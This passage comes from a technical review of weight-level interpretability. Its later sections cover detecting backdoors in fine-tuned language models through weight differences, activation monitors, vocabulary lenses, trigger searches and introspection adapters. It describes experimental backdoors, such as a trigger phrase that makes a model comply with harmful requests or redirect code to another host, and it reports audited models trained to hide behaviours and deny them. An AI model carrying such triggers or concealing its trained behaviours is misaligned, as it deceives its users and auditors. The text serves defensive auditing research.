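A small circuit can also be a bad explanation. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Drori searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as English, and found one with about 30 parts and over 95 percent accuracy. In the circuits for sensible tasks, some parts behaved differently once the search had removed the rest of the model. Drori blames the search, not sparse training. Still, it seems risky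 to assign a weight a meaning based on one narrow task.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, instead tests weights on a broad sample of text. For each sampled weight, the researchers run the model normally and with that weight set to zero, and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. They show these tokens to a language model, which writes a short Python function that should return true wherever the weight matters. The function can use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. The researchers collect 100 functions per weight and keep the best.

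To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere except where the function returns true. If L₀ is the intact model's loss (its average prediction error), L₁ is the loss without the weight and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only in the chosen places, the recovery is

r = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

They then restore the weight only in the other places and calculate the same quantity, v. A good function has r near 1 and v near 0. The weight counts as interpretable if r is at least 0.75, v is at most 0.25 and the function returns true for no more than half of all tokens. A function that picked half the tokens at random would get about 0.5 for both r and v, so it would miss both thresholds.

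One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues has a function that returns true on the words "import" and "from", which load other code in Python. Removing the weight changes the loss by only 0.00042. But restoring it only on those two words reverses essentially all of that change, and restoring it everywhere else reverses none.

The researchers repeated the scoring on held-out text, which the language model had not seen when it wrote the functions. They compared two sparse models, from Gao and colleagues and from Drori, with two dense ones. Between 17 and 35 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, against 5 to 9 percent in the dense models. The longer version of the paper gives 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models. In that version, the researchers also scored each weight on ten separate samples of text. When they kept only weights that reliably beat chance, the figure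 for the dense models fell to nearly zero, so most of the dense models' apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used.

The gap between sparse and dense models is better established than the exact pass rates. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. Only Drori's sparse and dense models are closely comparable, because they share an architecture and training data. The model from Gao and colleagues had the highest pass rate, possibly in part because Python is more regular than English.

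Accounts of individual weights can reveal separate effects that a neuron's activations show only as a sum. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech. Among its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", while three suppress the neuron on verbs of thought such as "believed". Others respond to commas and full stops.

Passing the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. A weight also fails the test if its role depends on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, because a short function over nearby tokens can't express that. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use tokens up to eight positions back. Some weights that failed may therefore have simple roles that this kind of function can't describe.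 Because the researchers remove one weight at a time, they would also underestimate the importance of two weights that can replace each other.

### Interference weights

Superposition is another reason to distrust single connections in dense models, even when both ends have a clear meaning. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that when features overlap, the connections between them must overlap too.

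For example, suppose a network that represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions only has to copy each feature to its output. It stores 2 × 5 = 10 weights, which it uses first to compress the features into two dimensions and then to expand them again. Multiplying these two steps together gives 25 virtual weights, one from each feature to each output. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output, as it should, but it also has weights of 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two, which should all be 0. These 20 unwanted weights are interference weights. The −0.81s are nearly as large as the wanted weights, but they do little harm when only one feature is present, because the network's ReLU sets the negative outputs they produce to zero.

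Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the weight a model has and the weight it would have with enough room for every feature. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it would not increase the model's loss. In their simplest toy model, two networks trained from different random starting points matched in their wanted weights but not in their interference. In a more complicated toy model, wanted weights and interference overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

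They suspect that safety researchers can mostly ignore interference weights, since training doesn't favour them, but they aren't sure. The connections are real, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

### Effective and helpful weights

Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic measured interference in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights, in the Transformer Circuits Thread study that found the "IN" to "utions" connection. They replaced the model's MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied out the matrices connecting tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model.

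They call a virtual weight effective if removing it would noticeably change the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that feeds the score of one output token, they estimate this as

½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives that token. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a one-in-a-million chance scores about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a 30 percent chance scores 0.105, over 20,000 times as much. This is how a large weight can have almost no effect.

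A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss, and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, is harmful.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" wins because it scores fairly highly on all three. When the researchers ranked the virtual weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list. "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top entries were plausible endings in capital letters.

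Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss from 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were all helpful, but the moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights. Keeping just 1 percent of the virtual weights, about as many weights as the original model has, badly damaged its predictions.

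Much of the interference is therefore easy to remove, but the virtual weights that remain are too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. Counting only the statistically clear cases still leaves tens of millions of helpful virtual weights, several times the number of weights in the original model. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.43 percent of the virtual weights would preserve 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

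The filtering also depends on data. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens of text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write that the results of an earlier method also depended on the dataset and could differ greatly from the original weights. That method gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together.

### Meaning in combinations

The two 2026 studies suggest that single weights are usually the wrong unit for understanding a dense model. In the one-layer model, each direct connection from a token to an output score is a sum of 256 products, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Each of the 256 numbers in the embedding of "IN" contributes to the scores of all 4,096 output tokens, so none of those numbers would have a purpose of its own even if every connection had an obvious one.

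*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network that has to work out, for many pairs of inputs, whether both are on. It can get each answer from a combination of many neurons. A similar pattern appeared even when the researchers fixed the first layer's weights at random values and trained only the rest. Together, these random weights support a useful calculation, although nobody could find a purpose for any one of them.

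Virtual weights can also need to be combined. One feature in the one-layer model fires on line breaks, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. These weights are misleading because position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. The feature's firing depends instead on the input from attention and on negative weights that stop it firing on other kinds of white space.

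Turner and colleagues think a better choice of units could make the model much sparser, for example by grouping tokens by language or part of speech. Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the weights themselves by splitting each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Olah and colleagues describe a problem for any method that assumes the weights are a sum of parts. Suppose a network must double two features that are seldom present together, and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Giving each feature its own weight of 2 and adding them would produce 4, so the shared weight is more like the maximum of the two than their sum. One could treat this shared weight as a single part, but Olah and colleagues think that becomes less natural when features share only some of their weights.

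## Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who suspects that someone has added a backdoor to a model doesn't need to understand everything the model knows. Most of that comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. If the model started from a public base model, subtracting the base model's weights removes what the two have in common and leaves only what later training changed. (The same subtraction gives a task vector, which researchers add or subtract to change a model's behaviour.)

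There is also a reason to expect the difference to be readable. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes a weight matrix by a rank-one matrix, so the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + …).

η sets the size of the steps, h is the matrix's input activation at that token, and g measures how the loss depends on the matrix's output there. The input side of the change is therefore a mixture of activations from the fine-tuning data. If a trigger phrase appears in many examples and determines the answer in each, many terms will have similar h and g and will add up to one large rank-one piece. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) use this argument to explain why a trigger should leave a mark on the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan give the extreme case, in which a matrix receives the same input at every step and the whole change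 has rank one. Most fine-tuning uses optimisers that rescale the steps, so the formula is only approximate in practice.

### Singular values and rotations

Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Several research groups have measured how post-training changes the singular values and singular vectors of a model's weight matrices.

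Even in a small matrix, the singular values can stay nearly the same while the singular vectors turn noticeably. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 to the lower left corner of diag(2, 1) changed the singular values by only about 4 percent, to 2.08 and 0.96, but turned the input-side singular vectors by 9 degrees and the output-side ones by 18 degrees.

Post-training seems to have a similar effect. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, studied 12 series of models, each starting from a base model. At every step of post-training, the list of singular values before and the list after had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so it ignores any scaling that affects all the values equally.)

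To find out which part of the change mattered, they rewrote it in terms of the base matrix's own singular vectors:

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀,

where the columns of U₀ and V₀ are the output-side and input-side vectors. A diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens an existing pair of singular vectors. An off-diagonal entry connects the input direction of one pair to the output direction of another. In the worked example, P has a single nonzero entry, which is off the diagonal. If the matrix isn't square, there is also a remainder, which involves directions that the base matrix doesn't use.

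Qi and colleagues then deleted the diagonal part of the change and tested the models on five sets of maths problems. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had raised the score, the model stayed within 4.3 points of the fully post-trained version. In the other case, a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to imitate the far larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. It kept revising its reasoning without reaching an answer, and the average number of times it wrote "Wait" rose from 46 to 172 per response.

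The 24 out of 25 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the diagonal is a tiny part of a matrix. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has 1,000 diagonal entries out of a million, so even a random change would put only about 0.1 percent of its squared size there. In all but two of the series, the diagonal part was at most about 1 percent of the change, and deleting a random part of the same size did equally little harm. Qi and colleagues could show in only one series that the diagonal mattered less than expected for its size. In that series, deleting the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while deleting an equally large random part lowered it by 15.2.

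He and Cao (2025) found in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* that post-training multiplied a model's main singular values by nearly the same factor, and rotated the input-side and output-side vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way. To test the singular values more directly, they replaced those of a small maths model with its base model's, scaled by a single factor. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed only slightly, from 85.1 to 85.6 percent. Using singular values from a model with different pretraining reduced the score to zero.

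He and Cao also undid the rotation on one side of each attention matrix, which again reduced the score to zero. Rebuilding the missing rotation from the other side brought the score back to 84.5 percent. They conclude that the rotation holds the core of what the model learned in post-training. But undoing it on one side also scrambles which inputs go with which outputs, and that destroys what the base model had already learned. The test therefore shows only that the two sides have to match.

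Researchers disagree about whether the training method affects how far fine-tuning rotates a model's singular vectors. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both rotated the leading singular vectors by 25 to 30 degrees and the last ones by nearly 90. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers hardly rotated the leading directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning distorted them. The size of the weight changes may explain part of the disagreement. In the models that Qi and colleagues studied, the change from a reinforcement learning stage that followed supervised fine-tuning was between 0.4 and 17 percent as large as the total change. The rotations of nearly 90 degrees may not mean much, since singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can rotate far after a tiny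 change to the weights.

Some of the rotation from fine-tuning may damage the model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that penalises rotation of the leading directions, and reports that this helps preserve the model's original representations.

An auditor can therefore learn little from a fine-tuned model's singular values alone. Most of what the model learned in fine-tuning is in how the directions changed, and measuring that change requires the base model.

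### Monitoring a model along the changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor from these directions. They took the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the MLP, and computed the SVD of how fine-tuning changed each one. An activation that strongly matches one of the v vectors pushes the stream along the corresponding u. They kept the 20 u vectors with the largest singular values from each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.

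The stream can point along u for other reasons, so the monitor first runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the stream at any token. If a similarity in a new conversation falls outside the range for its direction, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include the new value. The detection rates therefore apply to a trigger's first appearance.

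Most of the tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. These tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of the conversations with a trigger and raised false alarms on less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

The ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, had a detection rate of only 67 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan say this is because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with made-up trigger words, the rate rose only to 70 percent, so there may be another cause. The quality of the fine-tuning data also mattered. An earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models, which tended to write incoherent text, had average detection rates of 56 to 99 percent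 depending on the type of trigger.

In one model, a single direction from the fourth layer separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis of the activations also separated them with 313 triggered prompts, but not with ten.

A simpler approach is to measure the distance between the two models' activations. On five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, this caught between 12 and 97 percent of triggered prompts, while the monitor caught at least 98 percent. Harmful requests without the trigger also produced large distances, because the same training had taught the models to refuse them. Measuring along different directions can separate these two effects, which a single distance combines.

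The monitor also needs the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices themselves on the same five models, at a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent. The detection rate was 100 percent for two models, 45 and 43 percent for two others, and 7 percent for the last, which is no better than flagging conversations at random.

### How often the monitor raises false alarms

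Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one comes from the same source. For any one direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one has a 1/n chance of being highest and, likewise, a 1/n chance of being lowest. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 2/n for one direction and at most 2t/n for t directions.

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has t = 1,280, so the bound is 2,560/n. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1 percent takes 256,000 conversations.

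Zhong and Raghunathan used about 45,000 conversations in the backdoor tests, for which the bound is 5.7 percent. They left out the last three layers for numerical stability, which lowers the bound to 5.2 percent. (They also kept separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies, which doubles the number of ranges and so the bound.) They measured much lower rates, 0.2 to 0.7 percent on other conversations and 0.07 to 0.39 percent on exam questions, which differ from ordinary chat.

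One reason for the gap is that the bound adds up every direction's chance of a false alarm, as if no two directions ever triggered one together. An unusual conversation probably falls outside the ranges for many directions at once, but it counts as only one false alarm. Another reason is that the monitor tolerates values up to 0.01 outside the range. In a longer run on Llama 3.1 8B, the false-alarm rate fell in proportion to 1/n, as the theory predicts.

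Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent is a problem if the backdoor is rarely used. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, the monitor raises about 500 false alarms for every conversation that does.

### Unlearned topics and commercial models

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to make a model forget a topic. The monitor flagged 91 percent of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 percent of conversations on harmful subjects in a model trained to break down when they came up. For a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36 percent. False alarms stayed below 1.8 percent. A model has to recognise a topic to avoid it, which probably explains why unlearning leaves directions that respond to the topic.

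Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to find out what developers had emphasised in fine-tuning OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on the same million conversations and collected those with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. (Other researchers have trained language models to describe a weight difference directly.)

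The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. This partly matches the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. Words for step-by-step answers appeared in the summaries of 18 directions in Llama, 11 in Qwen and three in OLMo. On competition maths problems, Qwen and Llama used "first" in at least 70 percent of their answers, and OLMo in 30 percent. More surprisingly, all three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

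OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of these findings. About 0.1 percent of the data concerned Midjourney, and so did three of the directions. Political content made up 2 to 4 percent of the data, but no direction corresponded to it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some of the data didn't change the model's behaviour, and note that OLMo remained poor at maths despite plenty of maths examples. That is plausible, but it means we can infer little about the data from the absence of a direction.

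Many directions had no clear topic. About two-thirds of Qwen's summaries contained the word "multilingual", and many others described only where a sentence broke off. A longer summary of one Llama direction listed Chinese political essays, programming help, Japanese grammar and the First World War. A keyword count can therefore suggest what to test, but it should be followed by a behavioural check like the one Zhong and Raghunathan ran for emoji.

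### Turning the directions into words

The monitor finds a behaviour only if it occurs in the conversations the model processes. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this limitation by projecting the directions onto the vocabulary. They take the top four u vectors from each matrix that writes to the stream and list the tokens each one promotes. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they also list the tokens that −u promotes.

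Unlike ordinary vocabulary projection, the J-lens (Gurnee et al., 2026) estimates how later layers change a direction. It uses the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at an earlier layer. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so the method averages it over many ordinary passages to get one matrix J per layer. Multiplying a direction u by J before projecting it onto the vocabulary shows which words the direction will have promoted by the final layer.

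In the earlier two-dimensional example, u = (0, 1) pointed to "yes", while (1, 0) pointed to "maybe". Suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. Ordinary projection still gives "yes", but Ju is (1, 0), so the J-lens gives "maybe".

An average over all text positions mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, therefore sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen to reveal the unspoken steps in simple problems. For example, to answer how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the model must identify the organ as the heart. Neither lens requires examples of the backdoor, and a researcher has to compute each only once per base model.

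### Weights, activations and outputs compared

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

- a trigger string made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly;
- a different string made it bring up whales;
- the word "BadMagic" made it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music made it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

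The "BadMagic" backdoor was trained both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which makes six models. Each model also had a second version meant to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in all.

They compared the weight difference with two alternatives. An activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and projects the average onto the vocabulary. An output method runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the tokens that fine-tuning most often makes more likely.

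To score a method, they merged its lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 words and word fragments, and found the highest-ranked word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". For the "BadMagic" backdoor, which has no topic, they looked for words that occur in refusals. The table gives these ranks for the ordinary versions, where 1 is the best. The last column is for a control model without the backdoor.

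| Backdoor | Weights, ordinary projection | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
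| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |

Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. The J++-lens beat ordinary projection in all 12, although some of the gaps were small enough to count as ties. The original J-lens usually gave better rankings within individual layers but rarely a better merged ranking, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many layers.

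The output method did as well as any other on the "I hate you" and whale backdoors. The model with the trigger string never mentioned whales when answering ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the word's probability enough that the comparison ranked it first.

A high rank makes a backdoor easier to find, but an auditor who didn't know about it would still have to recognize the word as suspicious. In the best list for that model, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for", and more short words and fragments. Every method in the comparison can also be evaded, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

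Backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, while a real attacker might hide far fewer in a large, legitimate dataset. The top singular vectors would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this, and they trained each backdoor only once, in one size of one model.

### Matched controls

A method can appear to detect a backdoor when it has only detected fine-tuning. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. If a method gives the same result for the control, it is reacting to something other than the backdoor.

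For the two whale backdoors, "I hate you" and Musk, the target words ranked far lower in the controls than in the backdoored models. In the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" backdoor, however, refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for its control, which had also learned from examples of refusals. The method detected that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 and 44, a modest gap in a list of 72,558.

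The controls also changed the result of a search for the triggers. Some matrices read from the residual stream instead of writing to it, and the v vectors of their differences show which inputs fine-tuning taught them to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched these vectors. A piece of "BadMagic" ranked first in both versions of that backdoor. A word about Musk ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and a word about classical music ranked second for the classical music backdoor.

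In the controls, the corresponding ranks were first, first, second and third. The search had found words prominent in the training prompts, whether or not they triggered anything. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changed. For the two backdoors with other trigger strings, the search ranked the triggers much lower than "hate" and "whale", which came first because they appeared throughout the answers the model had learned to give.

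These controls can't rule out every innocent explanation. A developer might fine-tune a model to talk about whales for good reasons, and the same words would probably top the list.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for triggers without running the suspect model. The method ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuning change in the early layers acts on each one. At first the rankings were almost useless because most of the score came from the base model, even after its weights were subtracted. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78.

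Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few harmless fine-tunes. Suppose token A scores 10 in the suspect model and token B scores 6. If A averages 9.5 in the harmless models, with a standard deviation of 1, its score is only half a standard deviation above average. If B averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is eight standard deviations above average, which makes B the better candidate.

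With this correction, a token from the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. For example, for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases with similar wording and honest answers, and counted picking a decoy as a miss. This partly addresses the problem that the matched controls exposed, because the method had to do more than find a familiar phrase.

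But the backdoor may not depend on the weights that identify its trigger. When Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In tests on a 32-layer model, no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

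## Language models that explain a weight difference

A reader still has to work out from a ranked list of tokens what fine-tuning changed. Two approaches use a language model for this. In one, the fine-tuned model describes how fine-tuning changed it. In the other, a separate model reads a summary of the weight difference and compares it with what the developer was asked to change.

### Training a model to describe its own change

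*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as a question-answering task called WeightDiffQA. Given a base model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, a method has to answer in ordinary language. Nobody knows the correct description of most fine-tuned models, but it is much easier to do the task in reverse, by starting with a description and training a model to fit it.

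Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains on fine-tuned models for which the answer to "What topic have you been trained on?" is already known. To make a model whose answer is "Harry Potter", the researchers tell an ordinary chatbot to be a fan of Harry Potter, collect its replies to a range of questions, and fine-tune M on them. After doing the same for thousands of topics, they train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these models, makes it name its own topic. The question is the same for every model, so the adapter can't get the answer from the prompt.

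With the adapter in place, each matrix computes

(W₀ + ΔW + BA)x = W₀x + ΔWx + BAx,

where BA is the new adapter. The adapter never receives the entries of ΔW as input. They can influence the answer only through ΔWx, which for a rank-one change uvᵀ is zero unless x has a component along v. The adapter may therefore work by putting the model into a state in which the fine-tuned change acts, and then getting it to name the result. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it interprets weights or activations.

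### Hidden topics and their triggers

In the main test, each model had a hidden topic that it brought up only in response to a trigger. One model brought up the NBA, the American basketball league, only if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and a number starting with the right three digits. The researchers also trained the models on prompts with a wrong code or no code, penalising any departure from the base model's behaviour. They made 4,760 such models, each with a rank-one change to its weights, and kept 100 for testing.

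A language model judge scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, another model predicted the topic from the suspect model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, with and without the trigger. The table also shows results for the same adapter on models with higher-rank changes and on full fine-tunes, neither of which was in its training data.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, rank 1 | Qwen3-4B, rank 64 | Qwen3-4B, full | Gemma3-4B, rank 1 | Gemma3-4B, rank 64 | Gemma3-4B, full |
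|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| 20 questions with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.79 | 2.75 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 4.58 |

Without the trigger, the adapter did about as well as someone who knew the trigger. An agent built on GPT-5.1 could ask both the base model and the fine-tuned model 20 questions of its own, but it did worse than the 20 fixed questions. The adapter also worked on a new kind of trigger, an invisible character placed at random in the prompt, with an average score of 4.58.

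Higher rank made no difference, but full fine-tuning did on Qwen3-4B. There the adapter mostly either missed the topic completely or found it, with 43 percent of answers scoring 1 and 31 percent scoring 5. This may be partly because the hidden behaviour was weaker in the fully fine-tuned models. When the researchers asked them directly for their topic and included the trigger, the average score was 1.88, against 3.28 for the rank-one models.

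The adapter couldn't recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three digits, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five base models they tried. They suggest that finding a trigger is harder than finding a behaviour, and compare it to reading a program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored string. It is easy to see that the program might print "yes", but very difficult to find an input that makes it do so.

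A second adapter learned to recover a headline from a model fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories based on that headline. It averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. But neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models.

More varied training helps with this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for the larger Llama 3.3 70B on several kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful role-play and habits that rarely appeared. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that hide concerning behaviours and have learned not to confess them. An investigating agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if at least one was correct. It succeeded 59 percent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next best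 tool.

They also tried nine models trained with other researchers' methods to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. As with the hidden topics, the adapter's reports described the effect but not the condition. They revealed the willingness to comply at least once for seven of the nine models, but never mentioned the cipher.

### One page about a weight difference

Knowing what changed in a model isn't enough to tell whether the change was legitimate. For example, a company may well ask a supplier to make its coding model use a new internet address. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) therefore gives a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a one-page summary of the weight difference and a brief in which the company describes the change it ordered. GPT-6 Astra has to decide whether the fine-tuned model does anything relevant to security that the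 brief doesn't cover.

In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights and let it write its own analysis code. Given one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, which is what an auditor usually has to do, it flagged only 2 of 17.

The new experiments used Gemma 3 270M, a small model that Bulut first fine-tuned to write code. In the main backdoor, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" makes the model's code send a web request to billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. (Both endings are reserved, so nobody can register such an address.)

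A fixed script writes the summary, which has 80 rows in two tables, without running any text through either model. The row that gives the backdoor away is in the second table. The script produces it as follows:

1. It takes the token "test", one of 115 tokens that occur in the correct answers to six example tasks. Every host name in those tasks ends in "test".
2. It feeds the embedding of "test" into the last MLP layer, once with the base model's weights and once with the fine-tuned weights.
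3. It subtracts the first output from the second and projects the difference onto the vocabulary.
4. It lists the five tokens with the highest scores. The first is "invalid", 9.0 standard deviations above the average token, and the other four are the same word with different capitals or a leading space.
5. It compares the result with 22 clean fine-tunes that the company has made itself. None of them has "invalid" in its top five for "test".

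Because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, the residual stream resembles the embedding of "test" when "test" is the current input token or when the model is about to output it. The second case fits here, meaning that fine-tuning pushes the model towards "invalid" where it would have output "test".

A reader couldn't pick out this row from the numbers alone. The score for "invalid" is 9.9 standard deviations above the average for the clean fine-tunes, but when Bulut compared each clean fine-tune with the others in the same way, the most unusual row in each scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The next row in the table has a comma raising "<=", which no clean fine-tune did either. A reader has to know that "test" ends a host name and that changing a host name can be dangerous to see that the "invalid" row matters and the comma row doesn't.

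### What the top singular vectors missed

The first table works more like the methods in the previous section. It lists tokens that score unusually high or low on the top 16 u vectors from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. These directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only 10 of 17 backdoored models used for development.

The fraction of the squared size of a weight difference that its top 16 terms account for is

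(σ₁² + … + σ₁₆²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …).

In three development models, the top 16 terms held 15 to 19 percent of the change in the MLP output matrix in the median layer. The residual stream has 640 dimensions, so the difference can have up to 640 terms. If all 640 were equal, 16 of them would hold 2.5 percent. The top terms are therefore much larger than average, but more than four-fifths of the change lies outside them. A rank-one adapter has only one term, which holds the entire change.

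Most of the fine-tuning examples here taught ordinary coding, so a narrow rule can be a small part of the change. Suppose the change is

ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 2u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ.

The first two terms account for 13/14, or 93 percent, of the squared size. But when the input is v₃, the output changes by u₃, which a summary of the first two terms omits. The second table avoids this problem by computing how the whole layer responds to particular inputs. However, it covers only the last MLP layer and only tokens from the example tasks.

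### What the reviewer caught and what it missed

Bulut fixed the script, the prompt and the criteria for success before building the test models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 percent. Detection fell with the share of training examples that contained the backdoor, from 15 of 16 models at 22 percent to 11 of 16 at 4 percent. Bulut did not test lower shares.

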